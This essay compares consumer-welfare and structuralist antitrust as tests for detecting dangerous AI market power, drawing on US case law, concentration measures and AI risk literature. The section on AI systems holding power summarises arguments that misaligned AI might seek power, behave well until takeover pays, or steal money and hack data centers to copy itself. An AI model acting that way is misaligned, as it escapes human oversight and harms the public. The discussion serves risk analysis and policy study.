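# Consumer-welfare and structuralist antitrust as tests for dangerous AI market power

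## Background: antitrust law and the worry about AI

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits what firms may do to escape or suppress competition. US antitrust law consists of a few short federal statutes and more than a century of court decisions interpreting them. Lawyers and economists disagree about its purpose. Under the dominant view, the consumer welfare standard, a restraint on competition is unlawful only if it leaves buyers (or other trading partners) worse off. Structuralists hold that the structure of a market, such as the number and size of its firms, is itself a proper ground for antitrust action. Many also argue on political grounds that a firm with enough economic power can sway the government that ought to restrain it.

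The disagreement between consumer-welfare and structuralist antitrust is decades old. It matters for AI because a company that sells AI, or a business run by AI systems, might become very powerful while its customers were entirely satisfied.

### What the statutes forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Read literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, but the Supreme Court long ago limited it to unreasonable restraints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, gives the example of an agreement between two people to form a partnership, which restrains trade in a sense but may be lawful. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids are unlawful whatever the justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", looking at how much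 power the parties have and how their agreement affects competition.

Section 2 of the same Act forbids monopolization, along with attempts and conspiracies to monopolize. Unlike section 1, it applies to a firm acting alone.

In 1914, section 7 of the Clayton Act added a ban on any merger or acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" lets the government act on a risk before any harm has occurred. The Department of Justice, the other enforcement agency, describes section 7 in the *Overview* of its 2023 Merger Guidelines as a means of stopping anticompetitive tendencies in their incipiency. Since 1976, firms that plan large mergers have also had to notify both agencies and wait before closing the deal. Merger law is thus the forward-looking part of antitrust, but it applies only to mergers and acquisitions, so a firm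 that grows by winning customers doesn't have to notify the agencies or wait for approval.

### Why monopoly alone is lawful

Only section 2, then, applies to a firm that grows on its own, and it requires proof of two things. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), the firm must have monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60 percent and substantial barriers to entry. It must also have engaged in exclusionary conduct, which shuts out rivals by means other than a better product or better business sense. Selling below cost to ruin a competitor can qualify, as can tying, where a firm sells one product only to customers who also take another.

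The leading modern statement of this conduct requirement is the Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 telecommunications statute required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, to open its network to rivals. The rivals complained that Verizon was not filling their orders, and two regulators imposed payments and reporting duties on Verizon. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of the rivals, then sued Verizon under section 2.

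The Court rejected the claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful, and "an important element of the free-market system", because the prospect of such prices encourages firms to take the risks that produce innovation. A monopoly is illegal only when it is accompanied by anticompetitive conduct. Scalia also argued that a judge who orders a firm to share its facilities must then set the price and terms, which courts do badly, and that wrongly condemning a firm's conduct deters the competition that antitrust law exists to protect.

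*Trinko* left a narrow opening for cases about refusing to deal with a rival. In the earlier *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the company that owned three of a resort's four ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell tickets to that rival even at full retail price. The company seemed to be giving up profit to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko*, Scalia placed that case at or near the outer limit of section 2.

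Scalia defended the chance to charge monopoly prices "at least for a short period", which suggests that he had in mind power that fades as rivals catch up. The Court also gave weight to the fact that regulators were already supervising Verizon, and accepted that antitrust is more valuable where regulation doesn't already protect competition. These arguments would give less support to a lasting monopoly in an unregulated industry, but the rule would still protect it.

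### Market power, concentration and absolute size

Complaints about "corporate power" tend to run together several things that can come apart.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level for a sustained time. Suppose competing ferries would charge $10 for the crossing to an island. A sole operator has market power if it charges $14 year after year and keeps most of its passengers because there is no other way across. A café that raises its prices by the same proportion and loses all its customers within a month does not have market power.

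Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of one market. The agencies measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. In the Department of Justice's example in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent produce an index of 2,600. A single firm with the whole market would produce 10,000. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the two smaller firms in the example merged, it would rise by 800 points to 3,400.

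Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points and leaves either an index above 1,800 or a merged firm with more than 30 percent of the market. The firms can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new entrants would keep prices down, because concentration is evidence of market power but can sometimes be misleading.

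Absolute size is a firm's total resources across all markets, whatever its share of any one of them. A company with 5 percent of each of forty markets, each worth $10 billion a year, has annual sales of $20 billion. That is ten thousand times the sales of an island ferry that takes in $2 million. Yet the ferry is the monopolist, and the larger company adds only 25 points to the HHI in each of its markets. The larger company is the greater concern for anyone worried about money for lobbyists, lawyers and newspapers, but it would not stand out on either market power or the HHI.

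### From the structural era to the Chicago School and back

For roughly two decades after 1950, when Congress strengthened section 7, the Supreme Court came close to treating rising concentration as reason enough to block a merger. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), it established the presumption that the agencies still use and said that a 30 percent market share plainly threatens undue concentration.

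Three years later, the Supreme Court went much further in *United States v. Von's Grocery Co* (1966). The case concerned a merger between the third and sixth largest grocery chains in Los Angeles, which together made 7.5 percent of the area's grocery sales. The trial court had found no reasonable probability of harm to competition. The justices reversed, pointing to a fall in the number of single-store owners from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Congress had meant to keep a large number of small competitors in business, and had feared that a few giants would come to dominate markets like this one.

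That was strict by today's yardstick. Justice Byron White's concurrence put the merging firms' 1958 shares at 4.7 and 4.2 percent, so the merger would have added about 39 points to an index far below 1,000. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistency he could find in the merger cases was that "the Government always wins" (quoted in Brian Cheffins, *History and Turning the Antitrust Page*, 2021).

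Cheffins doubts that the period was the golden age that some reformers remember. Enforcement was uneven, and many large industrial companies held dominant positions without much price competition. The law was stricter with firms that merged than with firms that were already big. In 1968, a task force under President Lyndon Johnson reported a gap in the law and recommended legislation to break up entrenched oligopolies, but Johnson declined to release the report. In 1979, a national commission under President Jimmy Carter recommended a "no fault" amendment to the Sherman Act, under which a firm could break the law without culpable conduct. Congress enacted neither proposal, so the conduct requirement remained in place through even the most interventionist years of American antitrust.

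By then opinion was moving the other way. The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, argued that markets tend to correct themselves and that many of the practices the courts condemned had harmless or useful explanations. Robert Bork was its most combative advocate. The Supreme Court relied on Chicago writing in *GTE Sylvania* in 1977, and the Reagan administration rebuilt enforcement policy around Chicago ideas in the 1980s. Courts came to accept that antitrust is mainly about the economic benefits of competition, and they gave less weight to older aims such as protecting small business.

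The change shows in the caseload. The Department of Justice brought at least 221 cases over monopolization, exclusionary practices and vertical restrictions (such as limits that a supplier places on its distributors) between 1955 and 1979, but 22 between 1980 and 1997. *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022), the source of these figures, also reports that criminal cases rose from 21 to 61 a year as prosecutors turned to price-fixing, often by smaller firms.

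Scholars still dispute why antitrust enforcement weakened. Lancieri and his co-authors find little sign that voters wanted weaker enforcement, and conclude that big business promoted Chicago ideas because they were useful to it. Bush, Glick and Lozada (2025), in *Antitrust's Right Turn in the Late 1970s*, broadly agree, but put more weight on the profit squeeze of the 1970s and the growing political strength of finance. Cheffins attributes more of the change to foreign competition and to the public's loss of faith in government after Vietnam, Watergate and inflation. These accounts overlap, but if business influence was the main cause, the weakening of antitrust is itself a case of economic power turning into political power.

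The structuralist revival began in the 2010s. In a 2014 article that Hovenkamp cites in *Economics or Populism* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout and Lina Khan argued that growing corporate size and concentration undercut democratic self-government by giving large companies disproportionate influence over officials. The movement became known as neo-Brandeisian, after Justice Louis Brandeis, who had warned of "the curse of bigness" a century earlier. It gained a place in government in 2021, when Khan became chair of the FTC.

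The 2023 Merger Guidelines date from those years. They restored the stricter concentration thresholds of 1982, which the agencies had loosened in 2010, and they quote an old Supreme Court statement that competition helps to preserve democratic institutions. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *Here to Stay* (2025) that, after a change of government, the agencies' new leaders confirmed on February 18, 2025 that the Guidelines would remain in effect.

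Neo-Brandeisians have changed the political conversation far more than legal doctrine, according to Takigawa and Radic (2026), who defend the consumer welfare standard in *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again*. The Congressional Research Service, which takes no side in the dispute, likewise finds that aims other than economic welfare have little influence on the outcome of cases.

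### The worry about AI

People have long feared that private power might outgrow public power. In a 1938 message to Congress on monopolies, which Bush and colleagues quote, President Franklin Roosevelt warned that liberty is not safe if people let private power become "stronger than their democratic state itself". AI gives people new reasons to think this could happen, and that it could happen through ordinary, lawful trade.

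An AI company is a firm, directed by people, that develops or sells AI. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have serious competitors in China. Their products now include agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In late 2026, businesses use agents to write and test software, do research and deal with customers, sometimes for long stretches without a person stepping in. A business that also gave agents control of prices, contracts and investment would be an AI-run firm, meaning one in which AI systems make the main decisions, regardless of who legally owns it.

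Suppose that an AI company sells a better service at a lower price than anyone else, and that within a few years banks, hospitals, tax offices and the army all depend on it. The company has bought no competitor, joined no cartel and shut no one out. Sections 1 and 7 do not apply, and section 2 requires misconduct, which has not occurred. Yet the company can now withhold something the government needs, and it has more to spend on politics than almost anyone. An AI-run firm might gain similar power by trading in dozens of markets at once with a small share of each, like the forty-market giant above. By the time officials decided that either firm was too powerful, they might no longer be able to do much about it.

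Acting early has its own drawbacks. Takigawa and Radic point out that AI involves enormous fixed costs and economies of scale, that large firms pay for much of the research and infrastructure, and that nobody yet knows which models, chips or forms of organization will work best. A government that broke up AI firms at the first sign of growth would give up substantial benefits, possibly to prevent a harm that would never have occurred. It needs a test that can distinguish dangerous firms from merely successful ones while there is still time to act. That test could look at what happens to buyers, as consumer-welfare antitrust does, or at firm size and market structure, as structuralist antitrust does.

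## What a test for dangerous AI market power must detect

A test must detect dangerous market power, meaning economic power that its holder can turn into political leverage and that is then hard to take back. Political leverage is the ability to change what a government does, through money, persuasion, information or the threat to withdraw something the government needs.

The argument that AI could produce such power has four premises:

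1. AI companies, or AI systems acting for themselves, gain large economic power.
2. They can turn that power into political leverage.
3. The leverage is hard to reverse.
4. Its holder's aims differ from those of the public.

The danger requires all four premises to hold. The maker of a popular video game may earn billions, but no ministry needs the game. The only contractor that can maintain a country's tax software has leverage, but only briefly if a rival could learn the job in six months. Almost every company wants something the public doesn't, if only a higher profit, so the premise about aims should be read narrowly. It applies when the holder wants something from the government that voters and their representatives would refuse if they felt free to.

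Antitrust most directly limits how firms gain economic power, because it can block a merger or stop a firm from shutting out its rivals. It also helps keep that power reversible, because a government that can buy from someone else can withstand a supplier's threat. It does less to stop firms from turning wealth into leverage, which rules on campaign money, lobbying and government purchasing address more directly. Antitrust cannot change anyone's aims, but officials who keep power divided don't have to find out whose aims are good, which is very useful when aims are hidden.

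### When people hold the power

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) consider what would happen if AI companies achieved their stated goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. Customers could use AGI for any desk work and, with suitable machines, for physical work too, so the market for the models would be the entire economy. Korinek and Vipra conclude that concentration in that market would probably give whoever controlled the systems an "unprecedented accumulation of power", and that this power would reach well into politics.

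In this scenario, a firm that dominated its market would also be very large in absolute terms. If one market grew to the size of the economy, a firm with 40 percent of it would be both.

Korinek and Vipra call the scenario speculative and describe fierce competition among AI developers in 2024. They also report that some economists expected little from AI, including Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that generative AI would add 0.07 percent a year to growth over a decade. These economists were pessimistic partly because they believed AI would not advance much beyond its 2024 abilities, but AI has since advanced a great deal.

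A more durable objection is that a large market share doesn't necessarily give a company power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that high concentration can mean that efficient firms have won customers. A company with 60 percent of the market has little power if its customers leave as soon as a rival releases a better model. Korinek and Vipra's conclusion therefore holds only if the large share lasts and customers find it hard to switch.

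### When AI systems hold the power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks whether AI systems might seek power themselves, leaving aside the danger that AI will empower the wrong people. He defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents achieve many kinds of objectives. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, business strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them.

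Such a system is misaligned if problems with its objectives lead it to competently do something its designers did not intend. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation. Much misalignment would pose no political danger. For example, he imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies town A and neglects town B. People in town B suffer, but the system isn't trying to gain control of anything more.

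Carlsmith worries about systems that do try to gain power. He expects this tendency to be common because money, computing capacity and influence are useful for almost any objective, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. He illustrates it with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The scoring gave no reward for touching the blocks and ramps, yet the players learned to take control of them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. Nobody was trying to train this behavior out, so the experiment illustrates the incentive but is little evidence of how a carefully trained system would behave.

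One objection is that humans have the same incentive to seek power and mostly don't behave like conquerors. Carlsmith replies that the effort required matters. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. In a later essay, he concedes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". To seek power, a system must find it worthwhile overall, given its alternatives, the chance and consequences of failure, and any reluctance about the means. He compares it to an employee who has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her firm and getting away with it, but who may decline because she likes her job, dislikes lying or fears the police. He now thinks it is much less clear whether advanced AI systems would usually have incentives that favor seizing power than whether they will be able to plan for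 it.

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, by multiplying six probabilities that ranged from 40 to 95 percent. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. He describes the numbers as unstable. By catastrophe he means the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, which would take far more power than leverage over a single government.

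An AI-run firm that merely makes money is hard to classify under this account. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts an AI as having "gone rogue" only if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. He notes that AI systems can also gain power without going rogue, for example when people make one the chief executive of a company. If owners tell an AI to run a freight business profitably and lawfully, and it does, it gains power as they intended. Yet in his 2021 report, Carlsmith lists investing and selling products and services among the ways a misaligned system might get money, and he adds that such a system's main route to power could be largely peaceful.

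Under these definitions, lawful profit-seeking is a borderline case. Suppose two AI-run freight firms charge the same prices and each saves $50 million of profit a year. The first saves because its owners want to buy more trucks, and the second because a rich firm with good lawyers is harder to shut down. Only the second is seeking power in the sense that troubles Carlsmith, but the two firms' accounts are identical. Knowing the owners' intentions may not be enough to classify a case either. Someone who tells a system to maximize profit may half expect it to lobby against costly safety rules, and Carlsmith admits he has no principled way to classify power-seeking that designers did not want but thought likely and risked anyway.

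An antitrust analysis can leave aside much of the uncertainty about whether AI systems would want power, because it matters less when the owners have ordered the system to earn as much as it can. A large fortune may also have political effects before anyone learns its purpose. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well long after its release, until open power-seeking became worth the risk, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety.

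Dividing the market among several AI-run firms might not help much if their systems shared the same fault. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. AI systems could likewise compete hard with one another while people lost control of the outcome. Competition is a better safeguard against one ambitious owner, because his rivals have reasons to expose and oppose him.

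### When states need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that does not require an ambitious owner or a scheming AI. Governments look after their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This need has historically given states reasons to build schools and extend political rights. The paper cites "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive because they depend less on their citizens' taxes.

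AI could put many more states in that position. Suppose a government raises $1,000 billion a year, $800 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and $200 billion from taxes on company profits. After AI has replaced most workers, people pay $300 billion and companies pay $700 billion. A general strike would then threaten less than a third of the government's income, down from four-fifths. If a single AI company pays $300 billion of the company taxes, the government gets as much revenue from that company as from the entire population.

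Governments depend on their citizens for soldiers and police officers as well as taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the people they come from risks losing their loyalty. Automated security forces would remove that restraint. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose influence in these ways amid rapid growth and apparent prosperity, even as they became richer in absolute terms.

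*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence slowly declines. A technical stall or a political backlash could interrupt this process. Norway is another reason for doubt. It grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so strong institutions can evidently survive a fall in the state's need for citizens' taxes. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs Norwegians to do most of its work and staff its army.

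Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check. They answer that influence in one can also be used to do harm in the others, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to sway both policy and public attitudes. Attempts to protect people in one area can also move the problem to another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, for example, it gains economic leverage over them. These replies show only that the checks could fail.

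Antitrust can address only part of this danger. If a thousand competing firms did the automated work instead of one, the state would still have just as little need for human workers. Competition policy can affect how many companies the state depends on, but it cannot make the state depend on its citizens again.

### Routes from wealth to leverage

Economic power can become political leverage by at least four routes, and each grows with a different quantity.

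The most familiar way for a company to gain political influence is to spend money on lobbyists, campaign donations, friendly research and jobs for former officials, though how much such spending changes policy is contested. The company's absolute size is what matters for this kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies building AI already have a financial incentive to resist some forms of regulation.

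Control of information depends more on reach. If most people in a country asked one company's AI assistant their political questions, the company could favor some answers over others without buying a newspaper or making a donation. The effect could be stronger inside government, where Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A company could have this influence through a free product that earned it little.

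A state depends more on a supplier when it has fewer substitutes. If an army's logistics run on one company's AI and a replacement would take three years, ministers will hesitate to oppose that company, even if it never threatens them. This is close to ordinary market power, except that the company gains favorable policy as well as higher prices.

The state can also come to depend on a company's profits. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses an economic model to show that concentration can make broad public benefits from AI easier to fund, because it leaves larger profits to draw on, but it also acknowledges concerns about dependency and bargaining power. If a government had promised every household a payment from those profits, opening the market to competition would cut its own budget, and voters might well side with the monopolist.

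When workers lose bargaining power, employers and the state lose a check on their power. Strikes succeed when an employer, or the state, cannot quickly replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI can do the same jobs. This loss comes from automation across the whole economy, so it may be severe even where no firm is especially large or dominant.

Some economic power doesn't come from trade. Carlsmith includes theft and hacking among the means open to a misaligned system. An AI that stole $1 billion, or broke into data centers to run copies of itself, would have no customers, prices or market share. Neither antitrust test would detect its power, because it would not be market power. Such cases are a matter for criminal law and computer security, and it would be unfair to count them against either test. Antitrust becomes relevant again if the AI uses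 the stolen money to buy up competing businesses.

### Five yardsticks for the two tests

A test can miss a dangerous firm or raise a false alarm by condemning a harmless one. Making a test stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and when dangerous firms are rare, the false alarms can far outnumber the dangerous firms caught. If five of 1,005 large firms are dangerous, a test that catches four of them and wrongly condemns 5 percent of the others will condemn 54 firms, 50 of them harmless. Assuming that action against a dangerous firm always averts the harm, the test is worth using only if a miss does more than 12.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

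Someone who thinks the leverage would be permanent may readily accept that ratio, but someone who expects governments to recover from their mistakes will not, especially if breaking up a harmless firm destroys a valuable service. Much of the disagreement about how strict antitrust should be is about this ratio, which no one has measured for AI.

An accurate test can still give its warning too late. Suppose a government could restrain a company in its seventh year but no longer in its eighth. If a test first flags the company in year four, and investigation takes two years and litigation five, the judgment arrives in year eleven. Tests should therefore be compared by the time between their first warning and the point of no return, minus the time officials need to act. If prosperity hides the early stages, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a test based on visible harm will give its warning late.

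A court must also be able to use the test. Judges need facts that each side can prove and dispute, and firms need to know in advance what would put them in breach. Market shares and prices meet these requirements fairly well, even if the parties dispute them for years, but political influence has no agreed unit of measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount those systems spend without supervision. A court could establish the last two for a particular firm from its records. AI's share of national output describes a whole economy, so it can't show whether a particular firm is in breach.

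The last criterion is whether a finding leads to a remedy. A court might correctly conclude that a company has power over the army because it controls the army's supplies, yet be unable to issue any order that wouldn't cut those supplies off. If an AI system holds the power, splitting the company in two could leave copies of the same system in charge of both halves.

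## The consumer welfare standard

The consumer welfare standard judges a restraint on competition by its effect on buyers and other trading partners. It applies only after someone has identified a restraint, such as a merger, an agreement on prices or a contract that keeps rivals out. Courts took the phrase "consumer welfare" from Robert Bork, who meant something different by it.

### From Bork to the Supreme Court

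The Sherman Act does not mention consumer welfare. In *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act* (1966), Bork argued that Congress had nevertheless meant consumer welfare to be the only value courts apply. He criticized opinions such as Judge Learned Hand's in *Alcoa* (1945), which condemned an aluminum company's monopoly partly because Hand believed that Congress disliked great industrial consolidations whatever their economic results. Bork complained that Hand gave no way to predict when such noneconomic values would outweigh consumers' interests.

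Much of Bork's evidence came from the rules that Congress expected courts to enforce. Congress wanted a flat ban on cartels, with no exception for those that kept small firms alive. It also accepted that a monopoly won by superior efficiency could be lawful, although such a monopoly threatens small rivals as much as any other. Bork conceded that many legislators also cared about farmers and small businesses, but he thought they expected these groups to benefit from the same rules. Grandy reads the record differently in *Original Intent and the Sherman Antitrust Act*, concluding that a consumer-welfare standard did not survive the legislative process and that Congress, if anything, focused on the behavior of producers.

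The Supreme Court took up Bork's phrase in *Reiter v. Sonotone Corp.* (1979), a case that did not require it to choose a standard. A woman who had bought a hearing aid sued the manufacturers for fixing prices, on behalf of all buyers in the country. The Clayton Act gives damages to anyone injured in "business or property", and the appeals court had held that this excluded people who shop for personal use. The justices disagreed, because someone who pays an illegally inflated price loses money, and money is property. Chief Justice Warren Burger also wrote, quoting Bork's 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, that the debates of 1890 suggested that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription".

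Ginsburg (2014), in *Bork's "Legislative Intent" and the Courts*, treats this as the moment when the Court adopted Bork's conclusion, which has been the foundation of antitrust policy ever since. *What Does the Supreme Court Have to Say About Consumer Welfare?*, a critical post on the antitrust blog The Sling, follows the phrase through later cases on college football broadcasts, cigarette prices, leather goods and credit cards, and finds that the Court never explained what it meant. The post contrasts these passing mentions with *Brown Shoe* (1962), in which the Court reviewed the history of merger law at length and concluded that Congress had accepted occasional higher prices to keep industries decentralized. The contrast shows how little reasoning the Court offered for such an influential phrase, though it is a little unfair because *Brown Shoe* was about the merger law of 1950 and Burger's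 remark was about the Sherman Act.

### Consumer surplus and total surplus

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for a good minus what they actually pay. In an example from Erik Hovenkamp's *Economics or Populism*, someone who values a glass of wine at $15 and pays $10 has a surplus of $5. Consumer welfare, as most antitrust lawyers now use the term, is the sum of these surpluses across a market. Total surplus also includes producers' profit. Herbert Hovenkamp's *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (2019) points out that Bork meant total surplus, since his 1978 book called consumer welfare merely another term for "the wealth of the nation".

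Suppose that demand for an AI service is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. The buyer who values the service most would pay almost $100, and each further buyer slightly less. Each unit costs $40 to supply. Competition drives the price down to $40, and buyers take 60 units. Their surplus is the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price, ½ × 60 × 60 = $1,800. A monopolist would instead maximize its profit, (P − 40) × Q, by selling 30 units at $70. Buyers' surplus falls to $450 and the firm earns $900. The remaining $450 of the original surplus is deadweight loss, which is the surplus lost on the 30 units that are no longer sold even though buyers would have paid more than they cost to supply.

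Now suppose a merger creates this monopoly but also cuts the unit cost to 20. The merged firm charges 60 and sells 40 units. Buyers are 1,000 worse off than under competition, but profit rises from zero to 1,600, so total surplus grows from 1,800 to 2,400. The merger would therefore pass a test based on total surplus, Bork's measure, but fail one based on consumer surplus.

The economist Oliver Williamson had calculated in 1968 that such trade-offs would often favor mergers. On typical assumptions, a 4 percent cost saving could offset a 20 percent price rise. Herbert Hovenkamp objects that Williamson started from a perfectly competitive market, where the customers who stop buying when the price rises barely wanted the product at the old price. Most mergers that the agencies challenge occur in markets where margins are already high, so each lost sale does more harm and the savings apply to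 fewer units. A merger that makes collusion easier can also raise prices across a whole market while only the merging firms save money.

His practical objection is even stronger. To weigh profits against buyers' losses, a court must measure the savings and estimate the demand curve, and he knows of no American judgment that rests on such a calculation. A court that considers only the effect on buyers need only know whether the price will rise or fall. He also finds hardly any American cases in which the choice of measure would have changed the result, so Bork's confusing label has probably done less damage than his other assumptions.

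The two measures give the same result when a firm grows by improving its product. If the earlier monopolist, which charged 70, makes its AI service so much better that demand becomes P = 180 − Q, and cheaper computing cuts its unit cost to 20, it now charges 100 and sells 80 units.

| Market | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old service, competition | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 0 |
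| Old service, monopoly | 70 | 30 | 450 | 900 |
| Improved service, monopoly | 100 | 80 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Improved service, competition | 20 | 160 | 12,800 | 0 |

Buyers are better off than they were even when the old service was competitive. The firm's profit has grown sevenfold, and the firm can spend it on anything, including politics. Under the consumer welfare standard, only the buyers' gain would count.

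The case would never get that far, because a better product alone does not restrain competition and the court would have nothing to test. To win, the plaintiff must show that some restraint prevents several firms from selling the improved service at cost. Showing that buyers would have a surplus of 12,800 if they did is not enough.

### Price and output as proxies

Courts rarely try to measure consumer surplus. They usually infer it from price and output, reasoning that a restraint must hurt buyers if it raises prices and reduces sales without improving quality. Either proxy can mislead on its own. The price of the improved AI service rose by 30 even though its buyers gained, and only the rise in sales correctly indicated that gain. Erik Hovenkamp gives the example of Uber, which sets fares for its drivers. If drivers competed on price, fares would fall, but many drivers might then quit and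 leave riders without a car. Lower output does not always mean harm either. The American Bar Association's accreditation rules limit the supply of law school places, but courts have not condemned them for that reason alone, since the rules may raise the quality of legal education.

AI could make both proxies fail at the same time. In *Antitrust in the Age of AI*, Chapman, an analyst at the economic consultancy Brattle, warns that generative AI could help firms tailor prices to individual customers and so move surplus from buyers to sellers. In the extreme case, which no firm knows its customers well enough to reach, the seller of the improved service would charge each customer the most they would pay, from 180 down to the unit cost of 20. It would sell 160 units, twice as many as before, and the average price would still be 100. Consumer surplus would be zero, but a judge who looked only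 at average price and output would conclude that buyers had gained.

Quality affects consumer surplus by changing what a product is worth to its buyers. If an AI assistant becomes less accurate while its subscription price stays the same, each subscriber's surplus shrinks. Innovation matters because it leads to better products or lower costs. Erik Hovenkamp gives the example of rivals that agree to spend less on research. Their agreement is plainly anticompetitive, although it may have no visible effect on price, output or quality for some time.

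Despite its name, the standard also protects workers and suppliers. If two AI companies agreed not to hire each other's engineers, a court would look at the market for engineers, and the engineers would not have to prove that subscribers paid more. But the standard protects workers only against restraints on competition. A translator who loses her job because an AI system does the work for less has no antitrust claim, because competition always causes losses of this kind.

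### The error-cost argument

Judges predicting these effects will sometimes be wrong. In *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) argued that they should err on the side of allowing doubtful practices. He reasoned that most cooperation in business is beneficial, so a practice that a judge doesn't understand is probably harmless. A monopolist's high prices eventually attract rivals, whereas a mistaken precedent can permanently forbid a useful practice. He also reasoned that an efficient practice saves money on every unit sold, while a monopolistic one does harm only to the extent that it reduces output.

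This last reason depends on measuring harm by total surplus. When the market for the old AI service went from competition to monopoly, buyers lost 1,350, of which 900 went to the firm as profit and 450 was deadweight loss. Easterbrook's comparison leaves out the 900. Someone who judges by consumer surplus has to include it, which triples the harm from wrongly tolerating a monopoly in this case.

Under either measure, false alarms can outnumber correct findings when harmful practices are rare. In Easterbrook's example, if 5 percent of tying arrangements are harmful and courts err 10 percent of the time, they will condemn about two harmless arrangements for every harmful one. He therefore wanted plaintiffs to pass a series of filters before a court began a full inquiry. They would first have to show that the defendant had market power and could profit by harming consumers. Unless the practice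 was a bare cartel with no possible benefit, the court would then ask whether competitors did business differently, whether output had fallen, and whether the plaintiff was a rival, who might be complaining about competition itself.

A fast-growing AI company would do well under these filters, because Easterbrook treats rising sales and market share as signs of efficiency. Baker (2015) points out in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* that looking at the defendant's own sales is a mistake, because a firm that shuts out its rivals can sell more even as the industry as a whole sells less.

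Baker accepts the method of comparing the costs of errors but argues that conservatives apply it with false assumptions, above all that markets quickly correct themselves. Defenders of that view cite General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, whose dominance took decades to fade. A study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990 found that they had lasted more than eight years on average and that antitrust enforcement had ended four-fifths of them. The sample leaves out cartels that fell apart before anyone noticed, although Baker cites work that generally supports drawing conclusions from such data. Dominant firms can also block the new competitors that are supposed to discipline them. Microsoft protected Windows by excluding rival browsers and the Java programming language, which might have made Windows easier to replace.

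*The Easterbrook Theorem*, an article that applies Easterbrook's reasoning to digital markets, says he argued that monopoly profits attract competitors, and that this limits the harm from missed cases more than anything limits the harm from wrongful condemnations. It says he never claimed that markets correct themselves perfectly. The record of how long precedents last offers some support to each side. The Supreme Court abandoned a rule on sales territories after only ten years in *GTE Sylvania* (1977), but its ban on resale price maintenance, where a manufacturer sets the price that shops charge, lasted from 1911 to 2007.

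The presumption is much harder to defend for dangerous market power. Easterbrook assumes that the harm from a missed monopoly shrinks as rivals enter the market. If the monopolist can use its position to obtain laws or government contracts that keep rivals out, the harm grows over time, and a wrongful acquittal may be the irreversible mistake.

### Separating the standard from the Chicago School

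Lina Khan and other neo-Brandeisians argue that focusing on consumer welfare brought Easterbrook's kind of assumption into the law. Erik Hovenkamp replies that the standard and the assumption are independent. He calls consumer welfare a principle and a diagnostic tool for cases where a practice clearly restrains competition but may or may not be harmful. It contains no theory of how markets work or how often judges err, so the people who apply it must supply one. Hovenkamp himself rejects the error-cost argument.

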